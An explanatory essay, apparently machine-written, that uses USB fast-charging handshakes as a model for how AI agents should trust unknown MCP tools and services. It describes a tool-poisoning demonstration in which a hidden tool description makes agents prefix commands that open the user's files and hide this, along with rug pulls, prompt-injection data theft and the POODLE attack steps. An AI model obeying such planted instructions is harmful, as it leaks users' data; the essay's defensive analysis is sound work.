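# Safe defaults for unidentified peers: the USB fast-charging handshake as a model for AI agents and their tools

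## How USB charging negotiates power, and how AI agents connect to tools

A Universal Serial Bus (USB) charger starts at 5 volts and supplies a higher voltage only after it completes a short exchange of signals, called a handshake, with the connected device. If the handshake fails, or the charger has no circuit for it, the supply stays at 5 V. A phone on an unfamiliar charger then still charges, slowly but without harm.

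One can read that arrangement as a general policy, which we can call the handshake rule. A peer, meaning whatever is at the other end of a connection, gets elevated privilege only after a successful handshake in which both sides take part. Otherwise, a fixed default limit applies. People who build and run AI agents face a similar problem. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, and it acts through tools, such as a function that reads a file or sends an email. Often nobody has checked the tool, and a company whose service receives requests from an agent often cannot tell whose agent it is. Whether the handshake rule would help depends partly on what a charging handshake establishes about the two sides, which is less than one might guess.

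### Rationing current at 5 volts

Electrical power in watts is voltage multiplied by current, so a charger can deliver more by raising either. USB 2.0 keeps the voltage at 5 V and limits the current. A device may draw at most 100 milliamps (mA), or half a watt, when it first connects, according to *Battery Charging with USB*, a guide from the chipmaker Microchip. The host computer then recognises the device through a procedure called enumeration. Microchip's *USB Power Delivery* explains that the device reports how much power each of its operating configurations needs, and the host checks this against the power it has available before activating one. The device may then draw up to 500 mA, or 2.5 W. USB 3.x raises the limits to 150 mA before configuration and 900 mA, or 4.5 W, afterwards.

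These limits hold mainly because devices obey them. According to Microchip, the device is responsible for staying within the current it has negotiated, and the charging port need not enforce that limit. The port has to do little more than protect its own hardware against a dead short. This works well enough for phones and chargers from competent manufacturers, but it would be a poor model for dealing with a peer that tries to exceed its limit. That matters when the peer is software that somebody may have written with bad intent.

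A wall charger contains no host computer, so it cannot enumerate devices. The Battery Charging specification, which reached version 1.2 in 2010, gave phones another way to identify a port. The phone runs two tests on the cable's two data wires, D+ and D−. In the first, it puts between 0.5 and 0.7 V on D+ and measures D−. If D− stays below 0.4 V, the port is an ordinary data port and the phone keeps to the standard limits. A reading above 0.4 V means the port is some kind of charging port. In the second test, the phone puts the voltage on D− and measures D+. A charging port that also carries data leaves D+ below 0.4 V, while one that only charges raises it above 0.4 V. The phone may draw up to 1.5 A, or 7.5 W, from either kind of charging port.

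To pass the check, a charge-only port just has to short D+ to D− through a resistance of no more than 200 ohms, which a plain piece of wire can do.

Some cheap cables have no data wires, so neither test can succeed and the phone stays at 100 mA. A phone with a flat battery cannot run the tests, but it may draw 100 mA until it has enough charge to try. If it has not enumerated within 45 seconds on an ordinary data port, it must cut its draw to 2.5 mA until it can.

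### Quick Charge

Qualcomm's Quick Charge goes beyond 5 V. Version 2.0 appeared in 2014 with a ceiling of 20 V at 3 A, which is 60 W, writes Lan (2023), in *Introduction to Quick Charge 2.0 and 3.0*, published by a laboratory that Qualcomm authorises to test such products. The device starts the exchange, and the first part is the Battery Charging test again:

1. The device detects a voltage on the supply line.
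2. The device puts 0.6 V on D+. The charger has joined the two data wires, so the voltage shows up on D− as well. The device holds it there for 1 to 1.5 seconds.
3. The charger separates the wires and pulls D− down. An ordinary charger would not do this, and the drop on D− is the sign that Quick Charge is available.
4. Once D− has stayed below 0.25 V for a millisecond, the charger starts to respond to requests.

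The device requests an output voltage by setting each of the two data wires, D+ and D−, to either 0.6 V (low) or 3.3 V (high). Particular combinations correspond to particular outputs. The charger waits 20 to 60 milliseconds to make sure the setting is not a glitch, then changes its output to match within 200 milliseconds. Class A chargers offer 5, 9 and 12 V, and class B chargers also offer 20 V. Version 3.0 added steps of 0.2 V. With D+ low and D− high, each brief pulse on D+ raises the output by one step and each pulse on D− lowers it by one step, so going from 5 V to 9 V takes twenty pulses.

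Few of these chargers come near 60 W. Texas Instruments' *HVDCP, USB Type-C, and USB PD* (2020) gives the general class as 9 or 12 V at up to 1.5 A, or at most 18 W, and the class A charger that Lan describes has the same maximum. If the device draws too much, the charger itself enforces the limit by dropping its output below a threshold for 20 milliseconds. It will not change voltage again until the device reduces its demand.

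Quick Charge doesn't identify the devices it connects, because neither side sends a name, a serial number or proof of a secret. The devices signal only with voltages, and anyone who has read a description like Lan's knows which ones to produce. A charger from any factory passes if it joins and separates the data wires at the right moments, and a bare circuit board with no phone attached can get 12 V by putting the right voltages on D+ and D−. Texas Instruments describes several companies' proprietary handshakes, including its own MaxCharge, that also signal with voltages and currents on the data wires.

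The handshake tests compatibility, which is reasonable because the danger it addresses is 12 V accidentally reaching a device built for 5 V. A device that does not support Quick Charge is very unlikely to hold D+ at 0.6 V for over a second and then produce a valid request. The handshake does not protect against a charger built to do damage, since such a charger can put 20 V on the line without waiting for any request.

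### Power Delivery

USB Power Delivery negotiates power through digital messages instead of voltage levels. The USB Implementers Forum, the industry body behind USB, released the first version in July 2012. The current international edition, IEC's *Universal Serial Bus interfaces for data and power* (2026), covers up to 100 W in the standard range and 240 W in an extended range. The messages travel on the Configuration Channel, a wire in the USB-C connector that is separate from the data wires.

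Even before the first message, a USB-C charger can indicate by the value of a resistor on that wire that it supplies 1.5 A or 3 A at 5 V. Three amps at 5 V is 15 W, six times the USB 2.0 figure, and the voltage has not moved. Anything above 5 V requires negotiation. Texas Instruments' *USB PD Power Negotiations* (2016) boils the official 36-step sequence down to eight, which are four messages and an acknowledgement of each:

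1. The charger sends its capabilities, a list of the supplies on offer. Each fixed supply in the list has a voltage, in units of 50 millivolts, and a maximum current, in units of 10 milliamps. The first item is always 5 V.
2. The device sends a request that picks one item by its position in the list and states the current it needs.
3. The charger sends an acceptance and begins to change the voltage. Meanwhile the device holds its draw below 500 mA.
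4. The charger sends a ready signal when the new voltage has settled, and the device may then draw the agreed current.

The practical guide *USB PD Negotiation* lists the options a 65 W charger typically offers: 5 V, 9 V and 15 V at 3 A each, and 20 V at 3.25 A. A laptop would request the 20 V option. The device has 24 to 30 milliseconds to send its request, and the charger has at most 550 milliseconds to change the voltage, so the user doesn't notice the negotiation.

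Sometimes no option on the charger's list provides enough power, but the device must still request one. The full specification, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Universal Serial Bus Interfaces for Data and Power* (2022), has the device request the default supply, set a flag to show the mismatch, and give a physical indication, such as a light, so the user can see why the laptop is charging slowly.

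Much of the specification deals with failure, and nearly all of its recovery procedures eventually return the supply to 5 V. If an acknowledgement does not arrive within about a millisecond, the sender repeats the message, typically up to twice. If that fails, one side issues a soft reset, which restarts the message protocol without changing the voltage. If the soft reset also fails, a hard reset returns the supply to its default state within roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds, and the output may drop to zero on the way. An error during a voltage change triggers a hard reset without a soft reset first. The reason given in the Bureau of Indian Standards text is "to protect the Sink", meaning the device that draws the power.

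A charger or device that does not support Power Delivery needs no special treatment. According to *USB PD Negotiation*, a charger that gets no reply to its list stops after 50 attempts and stays at the ordinary USB-C level. A modern device on an old charger receives no list and follows the older 5 V rules. This fallback adds a short delay. One development board in the guide starts in under 200 milliseconds on a Power Delivery charger but takes two to three seconds on a plain one, because its controller first tries to negotiate and fails.

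High power can also lapse. In the mode that lets a device adjust its voltage in small steps, the device must repeat its request within 14 seconds, or the charger goes back to 5 V. The extended range also requires regular messages. Its fixed levels are 28, 36 and 48 V at up to 5 A, which gives up to 140, 180 and 240 W. To enter this range, a device must already have a standard agreement and ask to enter, and the charger must establish that both the device and the cable support it. The checks get stricter as the voltage rises, which the summary "5 V until the handshake" leaves out.

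Not every product follows the specification. *USB PD Negotiation* mentions low-cost chargers that fail to resend their list after a hard reset, so the user has to unplug them. This fault is harmless because it leaves the device at 5 V. The guide also warns against fitting 16 V components in a product that only ever requests 9 V, because a protocol error could still put 20 V on the line. The default limit protects a device only as long as the charger's electronics enforce it.

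### A cable that cannot identify itself

A charger and a laptop may both support 5 A when the cable between them does not, and too much current makes a thin conductor hot. The cable does not take part in the negotiation, so the charger has to check separately how much current it can carry.

By default, a USB-C cable is treated as rated for 3 A. A cable with a higher rating has a small chip in its plug, called an e-marker, that can report the rating. Before sending its list of supplies, the charger can query the cable with a type of packet that only the cable's electronics recognise. If the chip reports 5 A, the charger can offer 5 A, which is 100 W at 20 V. If no reply comes, the limit is 3 A, or 60 W at the same voltage. Microchip lists the same two wattages for the highest of the older power profiles. A negotiation recorded by Texas Instruments shows a charger trying several times to reach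 a chip in the cable before sending its list.

The closest thing in USB charging to a rule for unidentified peers is the 3 A limit on cables that don't respond to the charger. The charger doesn't need to determine why a cable doesn't respond. The cable may be cheap, have a failed chip, or be a good cable that wasn't designed for 5 A. In each case it gets 3 A and still works. The limit is well chosen because any cable made to the standard can carry 3 A. If a cable could have carried more, the only drawback is slower charging.

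The rule has two weak points. A cable that does not respond gets 3 A even if its wires are thinner than the standard allows. The charger also relies on the rating programmed into a cable's chip and does not measure the copper, so a counterfeit cable whose chip reports 5 A would presumably get 5 A.

The levels so far, with the sums worked out:

| Mechanism | What has to happen first | Voltage and current | Power |
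|---|---|---|---|
| USB 2.0, before configuration | Connection only | 5 V × 0.1 A | 0.5 W |
| USB 2.0, after configuration | The host activates a configuration | 5 V × 0.5 A | 2.5 W |
| USB 3.x, after configuration | The same | 5 V × 0.9 A | 4.5 W |
| Battery Charging 1.2 | Voltage test on the data wires | 5 V × 1.5 A | 7.5 W |
| USB-C without messages | The right resistor in the charger | 5 V × 3 A | 15 W |
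| Quick Charge, class B maximum | Voltage exchange on the data wires | 20 V × 3 A | 60 W |
| Power Delivery, unmarked cable | Offer, request, acceptance, ready signal | 20 V × 3 A | 60 W |
| Power Delivery, 5 A cable | The same, plus a reply from the cable's chip | 20 V × 5 A | 100 W |
| Power Delivery, extended range | The same, plus the separate entry procedure | 48 V × 5 A | 240 W |

The default power limit therefore depends on the port. A phone that has negotiated nothing digitally may draw anything from half a watt to 15 W, always at 5 V.

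### Compatible, genuine and permitted

Power Delivery messages can include what looks like an identity. Teledyne LeCroy's *The Power Delivery 2.0 Protocol in Action* (2016), from a maker of test equipment, follows a Google Chromebook laptop as it connects to its own charger over an unmarked cable. The charger offers three supplies, the laptop requests one, and the two reach a first agreement. The laptop then queries the charger for its identity, and the charger returns Google's vendor number. If the laptop's software accepts that number, the two exchange some proprietary messages, and the laptop sends a new request for 20 V at 3 A, or 60 W, the most an unmarked cable allows.

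The vendor number is a 16-bit value that the USB Implementers Forum assigns to each manufacturer. The number is not secret, so any factory could program Google's number into its own charger, and nothing in the exchange that Teledyne LeCroy describes would reveal that it was copied.

Three different things are going on in that short trace, and people tend to run them together:

- Capability negotiation is each side stating what it supports. The charger's list of supplies is an example. It proves neither who the peer is nor that the list is true.
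- Authentication is checking that a peer is who it claims to be, usually by having it prove that it holds a secret key. The vendor number falls short of this, because it is a claim with no proof attached. (A separate USB specification does add cryptographic proof.)
- Authorization is deciding what a peer may do. The laptop's decision to take 20 V is one case of it, and so is the charger's decision to supply it.

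Each can occur without the others. A genuine charger may be faulty and still pass authentication, while an unbranded charger may be sound. Authorization does not require authentication either, since the phone and the charger both authorize 5 V for peers they know nothing about. The handshake rule depends on this because it always allows something, and the open questions are how much a handshake should add and what kind of handshake should count. Capability negotiation is enough to unlock 100 W from a charger, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is enough to unlock a company's email.

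### How an agent connects to its tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs software that runs a function when the model calls for one and returns the result. Each such function is a tool, and a plugin is a package of tools that a user or company installs together. Developers used to write a separate connection for every pairing of application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for making that connection once. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems.

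MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. *MCP Architecture* gives the example of the code editor VS Code, which creates two clients when it connects to two servers, one for files on the user's disk and one for the error-tracking service Sentry. The agent in the editor can then look up a crash report through the Sentry server and open the faulty file through the file server.

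The Model Context Protocol's architecture page assigns decisions about privilege to the host, which is responsible for connection permissions, security policies and consent, and the user's authorization decisions. The host corresponds to the part of the phone that decides how much power to take, and the client and server correspond to the two ends of the wire.

MCP has its own process for this, which it also calls capability negotiation. Under the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server declares, for example, that it supports tools or prompt templates. A client declares whether it supports sampling, which lets a server get text from the host's model, or elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question. Both must keep to what they have declared. The protocol has dropped its opening exchange, and these declarations now travel with individual requests,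 so strictly speaking current MCP has no handshake at that level. Each request also carries the client's name and version, which are "my-app" and "1.0" in the example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

This kind of label is much like the charger's vendor number. It is useful for compatibility and for tracking down faults, but any program can send it. The declared capabilities likewise indicate whether two programs can work together. Declaring support for tools doesn't reveal what a server's tools do with a file they receive.

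### Two directions

The problem of the unidentified peer comes up from both ends of this connection, and the two cases call for different evidence.

An agent's user might find an MCP server that converts documents and add it to a host, though nobody has examined the code. The tool then receives whatever the agent passes to it, and its description and output enter the model's input as text, where they can influence what the agent does with its other tools. The host has to set the limit on the tool's privilege. Elevated privilege might mean giving the tool a confidential contract, or letting the agent send email after it has read the tool's output. Before granting it, the user or the host's developer would want to know who wrote the tool, whether this copy is the one they wrote, and how it behaves.

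At the other end, an agent of unknown origin connects to a company's service, such as an online shop. The agent may search the catalogue, but it may also try to place an order or read a customer's purchase history. Here the company sets the limit. It needs to know whom the agent is acting for and whether that person has agreed to the purchase. Who wrote the agent's software hardly matters.

Charging has the same two sides. The phone protects itself from too much voltage by requesting only voltages it can take, and a Quick Charge supply protects itself from too much current by cutting its output when the phone overdraws. Neither defence protects the other device. A mutual handshake between an agent and a tool would likewise have to answer a different question for each party, and answering one may leave the other open. Many real connections raise both questions. When a bank offers an MCP server,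 the customer's host has to decide whether the server is really the bank's, and the bank has to decide whether the agent is really the customer's.

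## When a restricted default is safe

Computer security had a rule similar to the handshake rule long before USB. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing systems that protect data, and three of them apply to unidentified peers.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it has a positive reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, favor it mainly because it makes mistakes easier to detect. Someone wrongly left off a list of permitted users can't get in and complains, so the administrator corrects the list. With a list of banned users, the same omission lets in someone who should be kept out, and perhaps nobody notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit,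 which outsiders cannot use to enter.

Least privilege means a program runs with only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage an accident or error can do. Complete mediation means the system checks every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

The handshake rule differs from fail-safe defaults in that they allow no access, whereas an unidentified charger still supplies 5 V. Refusing everything is easy to defend on safety grounds but useless. Any default that allows some access needs an argument that it does no harm.

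### The rule as a formula

Let D be the default limit and E the elevated privilege. For a peer p, the handshake rule is:

privilege(p) = E if the handshake with p succeeds, and D otherwise

Now suppose that m malicious peers turn up and a fraction q of them pass the handshake. A malicious peer does harm h(E) with elevated privilege and h(D) at the default limit. Then:

expected loss = m × [q × h(E) + (1 − q) × h(D)]

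For this number to be small, and for the formula to describe what actually happens, five conditions have to hold:

- The default limit is itself harmless, so that h(D) is close to zero.
- The handshake proves the property that matters. If it proves something else, any competent attacker can pass and q approaches 1.
- The peer stays as it was when checked, because one result covers everything the peer does afterwards.
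- Something the peer does not control enforces the limit. Otherwise D is only a request.
- Limits hold when several peers are combined. The formula adds up harm one peer at a time, which is wrong if two peers can do together what neither could do alone.

In an example with invented figures, a company connects its agents to 1,000 unknown tools, 10 of which are malicious. Each malicious tool causes 100,000 dollars of harm at full privilege and 500 dollars at the default limit.

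| Arrangement | Harm from malicious tools that get more than the default | Harm from those held at the default | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handshake, full privilege for all | 10 × 100,000 | None | 1,000,000 |
| Handshake that 2 of the 10 pass | 2 × 100,000 | 8 × 500 | 204,000 |
| The same, with verified tools capped at 10,000 of harm | 2 × 10,000 | 8 × 500 | 24,000 |
| No cap, and a default limit that permits 50,000 of harm | 2 × 100,000 | 8 × 50,000 | 600,000 |

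The handshake removes about four-fifths of the loss, and 98% of what remains comes from the two malicious tools that passed. Lowering the default limit to zero would save another 4,000 dollars, while capping what verified tools can do would save 180,000. So a company with a decent default limit and a fallible handshake should focus next on the verified tools. The handshake rule describes their access only as "elevated", and it is expensive to
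take the easy reading, that a verified tool gets access to everything.

In the last row, the handshake works exactly as well as before, but the loss nearly triples. Two-thirds of that loss now comes from tools that failed the check.

The table leaves out the 990 honest tools. Suppose half of them cannot complete the handshake, and each loses 1,000 dollars' worth of usefulness at the default limit. The total loss of 495,000 dollars cuts the advantage over no handshake from 796,000 dollars to 301,000. By comparison, when an honest charger can't negotiate, its owner waits an extra hour or two.

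The assumed rate of one malicious tool in a hundred may also be too low. According to Wallarm's *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary*, Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 publicly listed MCP servers in 2025 and found tool poisoning, meaning hidden instructions to the model, in roughly 5.5%. That figure counts servers, not tools, but if 5.5% of tools were malicious, every total in the table would be 5.5 times as large and their order would not change.

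### Finding the 5 volts of an agent

Voltage is a single quantity, so five, nine and twenty volts can be ranked from lowest to highest, and every USB device has to tolerate five. Engineers can therefore find a safe level by measurement and set the default there.

An agent's privilege consists of many separate permissions, such as reading a folder, searching the web or sending an email, which can't be ranked on a single scale. Even read-only access, which seems the natural low setting, can leak data. To read a web page, an agent sends the page's address over the network. If the address belongs to an attacker and has a password appended to it, the attacker receives the password. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one countermeasure, in which software stops the agent from automatically opening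 any address that is not already publicly indexed.

An attack through an unknown tool can begin before the agent has used any permission. As soon as an MCP client connects to a server, it requests the list of tools and copies their descriptions into the model's context, the text the model works from. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack that uses only this step. The company's researchers wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reports on the user's computer. According to the description, the computer ran an operating system nearly identical to Linux, except that every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that lets every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. The researchers also included an instruction not to mention any of this to the user.

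The applications that Trail of Bits tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools, even though nobody had called the malicious tool. Blocking calls to unverified tools would have applied D correctly but would not have prevented the harm, because being listed already gave the tool a privilege.

The default limit for an unknown tool therefore has to start with its description. Trail of Bits recommends that users review descriptions before these reach the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers keep directories of vetted tools. A user can try a tool from outside the directory in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before giving it real data. A tool that has no real data and can't reach anything outside the sandbox is probably as harmless as software can be. But this default is less useful than 5 V, which does charge the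 phone, because a document converter in such a sandbox can convert only documents whose loss wouldn't matter.

A better default for some tools comes from confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as letting a borrowed program use data but not release it. The converter could run on the user's own machine with access to one file and no network connection. Its output would go to the user and not into the agent's context, where hidden text could steer other tools. The converter could still do some useful work under this default, but the default doesn't help with a tool that runs on somebody else's server.

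The problem is easier for the service. An online shop that lets an unknown agent search its public catalogue reveals only what any anonymous visitor can see. The shop may need to limit the number of requests, but this default is useful and close to harmless even if the shop knows nothing about the agent.

### What a successful handshake proves

A charging handshake tests compatibility, which is the property that matters as long as nobody is trying to cause damage.

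An opening exchange of messages cannot establish what a tool will do with the data it receives, which is the property that matters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, but its maintainers point out that a server's operator can put the read-only label on a tool that deletes files. Clients must therefore treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a tool without labels gets the cautious default values. The labels help sort the tools of a server that the user already trusts, but they are almost no help in deciding whether to trust a server.

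Authentication is more useful, but a proven identity helps with authorization only if the user knows something about its owner. Suppose a server proves that it holds an unknown developer's signing key. The user then knows that the same stranger signed this version and the last one, which is of some use later but is a poor reason to share a contract with the server.

Identity is more useful to a service that meets an agent, because cryptographic proof can show which customer the agent acts for and what that customer has allowed. But this proof doesn't establish that the agent is still following the customer's wishes. The agent may have just read a web page containing somebody else's instructions, and its credentials look the same whether or not it follows them.

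### A peer that changes after the check

Some charging agreements lapse unless the device keeps renewing them, which limits how long an outdated check stays in effect. A check on an MCP tool can also become outdated, because the server can return one description when a user approves the tool and another a week later. Developers call this attack a rug pull.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, give the condition a precise form. They model an MCP system as a sequence of states, with each listing, call or other operation moving it from one state to the next. The system has tool integrity if, for every possible sequence and every call to a tool t at step i:

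definition of t at step i = definition of t at approval

Software can check whether a tool's definition has changed since approval, and the check takes little computation. At approval, the host computes a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does. Before every call, it computes the hash again and compares the two. This is complete mediation applied to a tool's definition, since the host doesn't rely on the result of an earlier check.

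Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that sits between an MCP server and the host application. The program records the server's instructions and tool descriptions on first use and checks later versions against that record. It passes tool calls through to the server, so it works with existing servers and hosts.

Both methods leave the same two gaps. A record made at first contact doesn't show whether the original description was honest, so somebody still has to judge it. The hash also covers only the definition, and Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that a server's operator could change the program without changing its description. They suggest formal specifications, monitoring of what the tool does, and reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a program came from the published source code. But when a tool runs on a remote server,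 the user has no copy of the program to compare.

Timing also matters more than in charging. If a negotiation fails but the voltage stayed within range, the phone is no worse off after a hard reset. A host can revoke a tool's access just as fast, but it can't retrieve a contract that the tool has already sent somewhere. The check has to come before each use, because discovering a problem later does little about what the tool has already done.

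### Who holds the limit in place

USB charging enforces its default limits poorly, because it relies on devices to limit their own current and on the charger's electronics to hold the voltage down. An attacker who rewrites the charger's firmware, as in the BadPower attack, removes both the handshake and the default voltage limit.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found the same weakness in the US Air Force's shared computers. The panel behind the study concluded that the systems' designers had considered only "a benign environment". The existing controls limited the damage from accidents and errors, but a hostile user who could write programs for the machine could modify the operating system to bypass them. The panel also warned that adding controls to a finished system would not work. The description largely fits USB charging too. Few people mind, because hostile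 chargers are rare, but hostile software is more common.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends placing limits on an agent's tools and actions outside its reasoning loop, where no text in the context can override them. Examples are restrictions on which files a process can open and which network addresses it can reach. A developer can also write "never send files to an unverified tool" in the model's instructions, and the model will usually comply. But the tool's description and output enter the same context as that instruction, so the tool has some influence over whether the model follows it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise don't treat their labels as guarantees against data theft, and leave those guarantees to network controls and sandboxing.

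The formal counterpart is what Acharya and Gupta call privilege boundedness. In every state of the system, each agent a must satisfy:

effective permissions of a ⊆ capabilities granted to a ∩ (permissions of t₁ ∪ permissions of t₂ ∪ …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tools in use at that moment. The agent can take an action only if somebody has granted it permission and at least one active tool has declared that action. If a tool that declares "read files" tries to send an email, and no other active tool declares email, the system refuses even if the agent itself has permission to send.

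To enforce the bound, Acharya and Gupta propose signed tokens. Each token specifies a tool, the parameters and type of operation allowed, and an expiry time. The host checks the token before every call. They estimate that their full set of checks would add 4 to 9 milliseconds to a call, compared with half a second to five seconds for the model's processing. The estimate is based on measurements of separate components because they have not implemented the design. Even so, the speed of the checks is unlikely to be the obstacle. Someone has to decide what goes into each token for each task, which takes longer than the checks.

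### Harmless alone, harmful together

Permissions combine less predictably than the currents of several devices on one USB host, which add up. Acharya and Gupta give the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Neither tool is malicious, but an attacker who can influence the agent can make it read a confidential file with the first and email it out with the second.

Privilege boundedness, as written, doesn't prevent such chains, although Acharya and Gupta present it as a defence against them. If the agent may read files and send email, and tools for both are active, then both actions lie within the bound and the theft satisfies the formula. Their data confinement property does exclude the theft. It gives every piece of data a security label and forbids data from passing to a less trusted group of servers unless someone has explicitly authorised the release. But a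 model paraphrases and mixes what it reads, so a document's label doesn't carry over to a sentence the model writes after reading it. They call fine-grained tracking through a model intractable and leave it as an open problem.

Some combinations are much worse than others. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, singles out three capabilities:

- access to private data
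- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data outside is open to theft by anyone who can put text in front of it. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those planted in an email or a web page. Willison named this weakness prompt injection. An attacker can use it to make the agent send out the private data.

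Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which had all three by itself. An agent could use it to read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Authenticating the server would not have prevented this, because the server really was GitHub's. Willison makes a similar point about an MCP server for WhatsApp. Even if the user has installed nothing malicious, a stranger can send a message telling the agent to list the user's chats and forward them to another number.

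So nobody can set a default limit for one tool in isolation. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and that the risk depends on the whole session. Adding a tool that is harmless by itself can make the combination of tools dangerous.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a limit that developers can apply. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the following: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer can block an attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it without access to real private data, or having it send mail only if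 either the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which two it has during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens anything private.

An unknown tool can use up this allowance on its own. Its description and output are untrusted content by definition. If it runs on a remote server, it is also an outside connection, because whatever the agent passes to it leaves the user's control. Those are two of the three, so the session can't include private data. A local tool without a network connection adds only untrusted content, so the session can include private data as long as the agent has no other way to send it out. Limiting a session this way is closer to a 5-volt setting for agents than a blanket read-only mode is.

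An agent restricted by Meta's rule is still not as safe as a USB port at its default 5 V. If it reads untrusted input and can change things, it can do damage without access to private data. For instance, a planted instruction could make it delete a public page or post spam. Meta accepts that its rule leaves other risks, including an agent's own mistakes and a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

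Acharya and Gupta propose a table that sets whether an agent may call one tool after it has called another in the same session. Such a table can forbid sending email after reading files, but the ban would apply in every session, including those in which the agent has read nothing untrusted. To block the dangerous case without blocking the ordinary one, the host has to track what the session has been exposed to.

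### Less authority or weaker checks

USB charging falls back to something safer if the handshake fails, but the same description could fit a design that let attackers into people's web accounts.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and SSL 3.0 is an obsolete predecessor. TLS has a sound way to choose a version, which the client and server authenticate during the handshake. But some servers mishandled offers of newer versions, and many browsers worked around this by retrying failed handshakes with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the downgrade dance and points out that an attacker who controls the network can make the handshakes fail on purpose.

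SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks, often of 16 bytes, and fills out the last one with padding. It verifies the message itself but not the contents of the padding, except that the final byte has to give the padding's length. The attack, called POODLE, uses that gap to steal a cookie, the secret string that keeps a user logged in to a site:

1. The attacker disrupts every newer handshake until the browser settles for SSL 3.0.
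2. A script on some other web page makes the browser send requests to the target site. The browser attaches the cookie to each one.
3. The script adjusts the length of the request so that padding fills the whole last block and the first unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block.
4. The attacker intercepts the encrypted request and overwrites the last block with a copy of the block that contains the cookie byte.
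5. The server usually rejects the result. About once in 256 attempts, the copied block happens to decrypt to something that ends in 15, the right value for a full block of padding, and the server accepts it.
6. Acceptance gives the attacker an equation. Combining 15 with two encrypted bytes that the attacker has already seen yields the cookie byte. The script then shifts the request by one position and starts on the next byte.

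A 16-character cookie takes about 4,096 requests on average, which a script can send without the user noticing.

When a handshake fails, a USB charger reduces the power available to the device, so an attacker who jams the handshake only slows the charging. The browser instead reduced the protection on the connection and kept sending the same cookie, with the same power over the user's account. An attacker who jammed its handshake could therefore take over the account.

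Möller and colleagues recommend turning off SSL 3.0 or having the browser mark each retry as a retry. A server that supports a newer version then refuses the marked connection, because the mark means that something interfered. The mark helps only if both sides have adopted it.

An attacker can also weaken a handshake that appears to succeed. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, an attack that exploits a TLS option left over from 1990s export restrictions on strong encryption. In the vulnerable version of TLS, the server signed the numbers for the key exchange but not the name of the chosen method. An attacker in the middle could therefore ask the server for the weak export method, tell the browser that the server had picked a normal one, and pass along the server's genuine signature. After a week of precomputation on a commonly used 512-bit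 prime, the researchers could break a single key exchange in about 70 seconds. In 2015 the attack applied to 8.4% of the million most popular sites that used encryption.

The lesson from Logjam for agents is that a signature protects only what it covers. If a server signed a tool's name but not its permissions or version, someone between the client and the server could attach the signature to an offer with different permissions or a different version. In Acharya and Gupta's design, the server signs the tool's definition, version, timestamp and dependencies together, and the client rejects a version older than the one it has seen.

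POODLE suggests asking what an attacker gains by making the handshake fail. If a host can't verify a tool's signature but loads the tool with its usual permissions after showing a warning, an attacker only has to strip the signature and wait for someone to click through. An attacker also gains if a client that fails to log in through OAuth, the standard for limited access to an account, retries with an old password that unlocks the whole account. If the host instead opens a new session with no private data in it, the attacker gains very little by breaking the handshake.

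## Formal verification and laboratory attacks on the USB handshake

Charging handshakes test compatibility, and for most of USB's history that was all its designers wanted them to do. In 2014 the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF) argued that an attacker would need physical access to a device to corrupt it, and advised consumers to make sure their devices came from a trusted source. In *SoK*, a 2018 survey of USB attacks and defences, Tian, Scaife and colleagues object that consumers had no way to find out where a device came from.

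The USB 3.0 Promoter Group (2016), six companies including Intel and Microsoft, announced USB Type-C Authentication, a specification that adds cryptographic proof of identity to the connection.

### How USB Type-C Authentication works

The announcement suggests that a traveller's phone could accept power only from certified chargers, and that a company's computers could open only verified storage devices. Both policies are stricter than the handshake rule, because a peer that fails gets nothing, not even 5 V.

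The scheme relies on certificates, signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. USB-IF signs a certificate for each manufacturer, and the manufacturer signs one for each device, so a computer can trace a device back to USB-IF through a chain of signatures. The device also stores the private key that matches its certificate. Other organisations may start their own chains, and Tian and colleagues note that the specification sets no rules for how they vet anyone. A device can hold up to eight chains.

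When a computer checks a device, the exchange has three steps:

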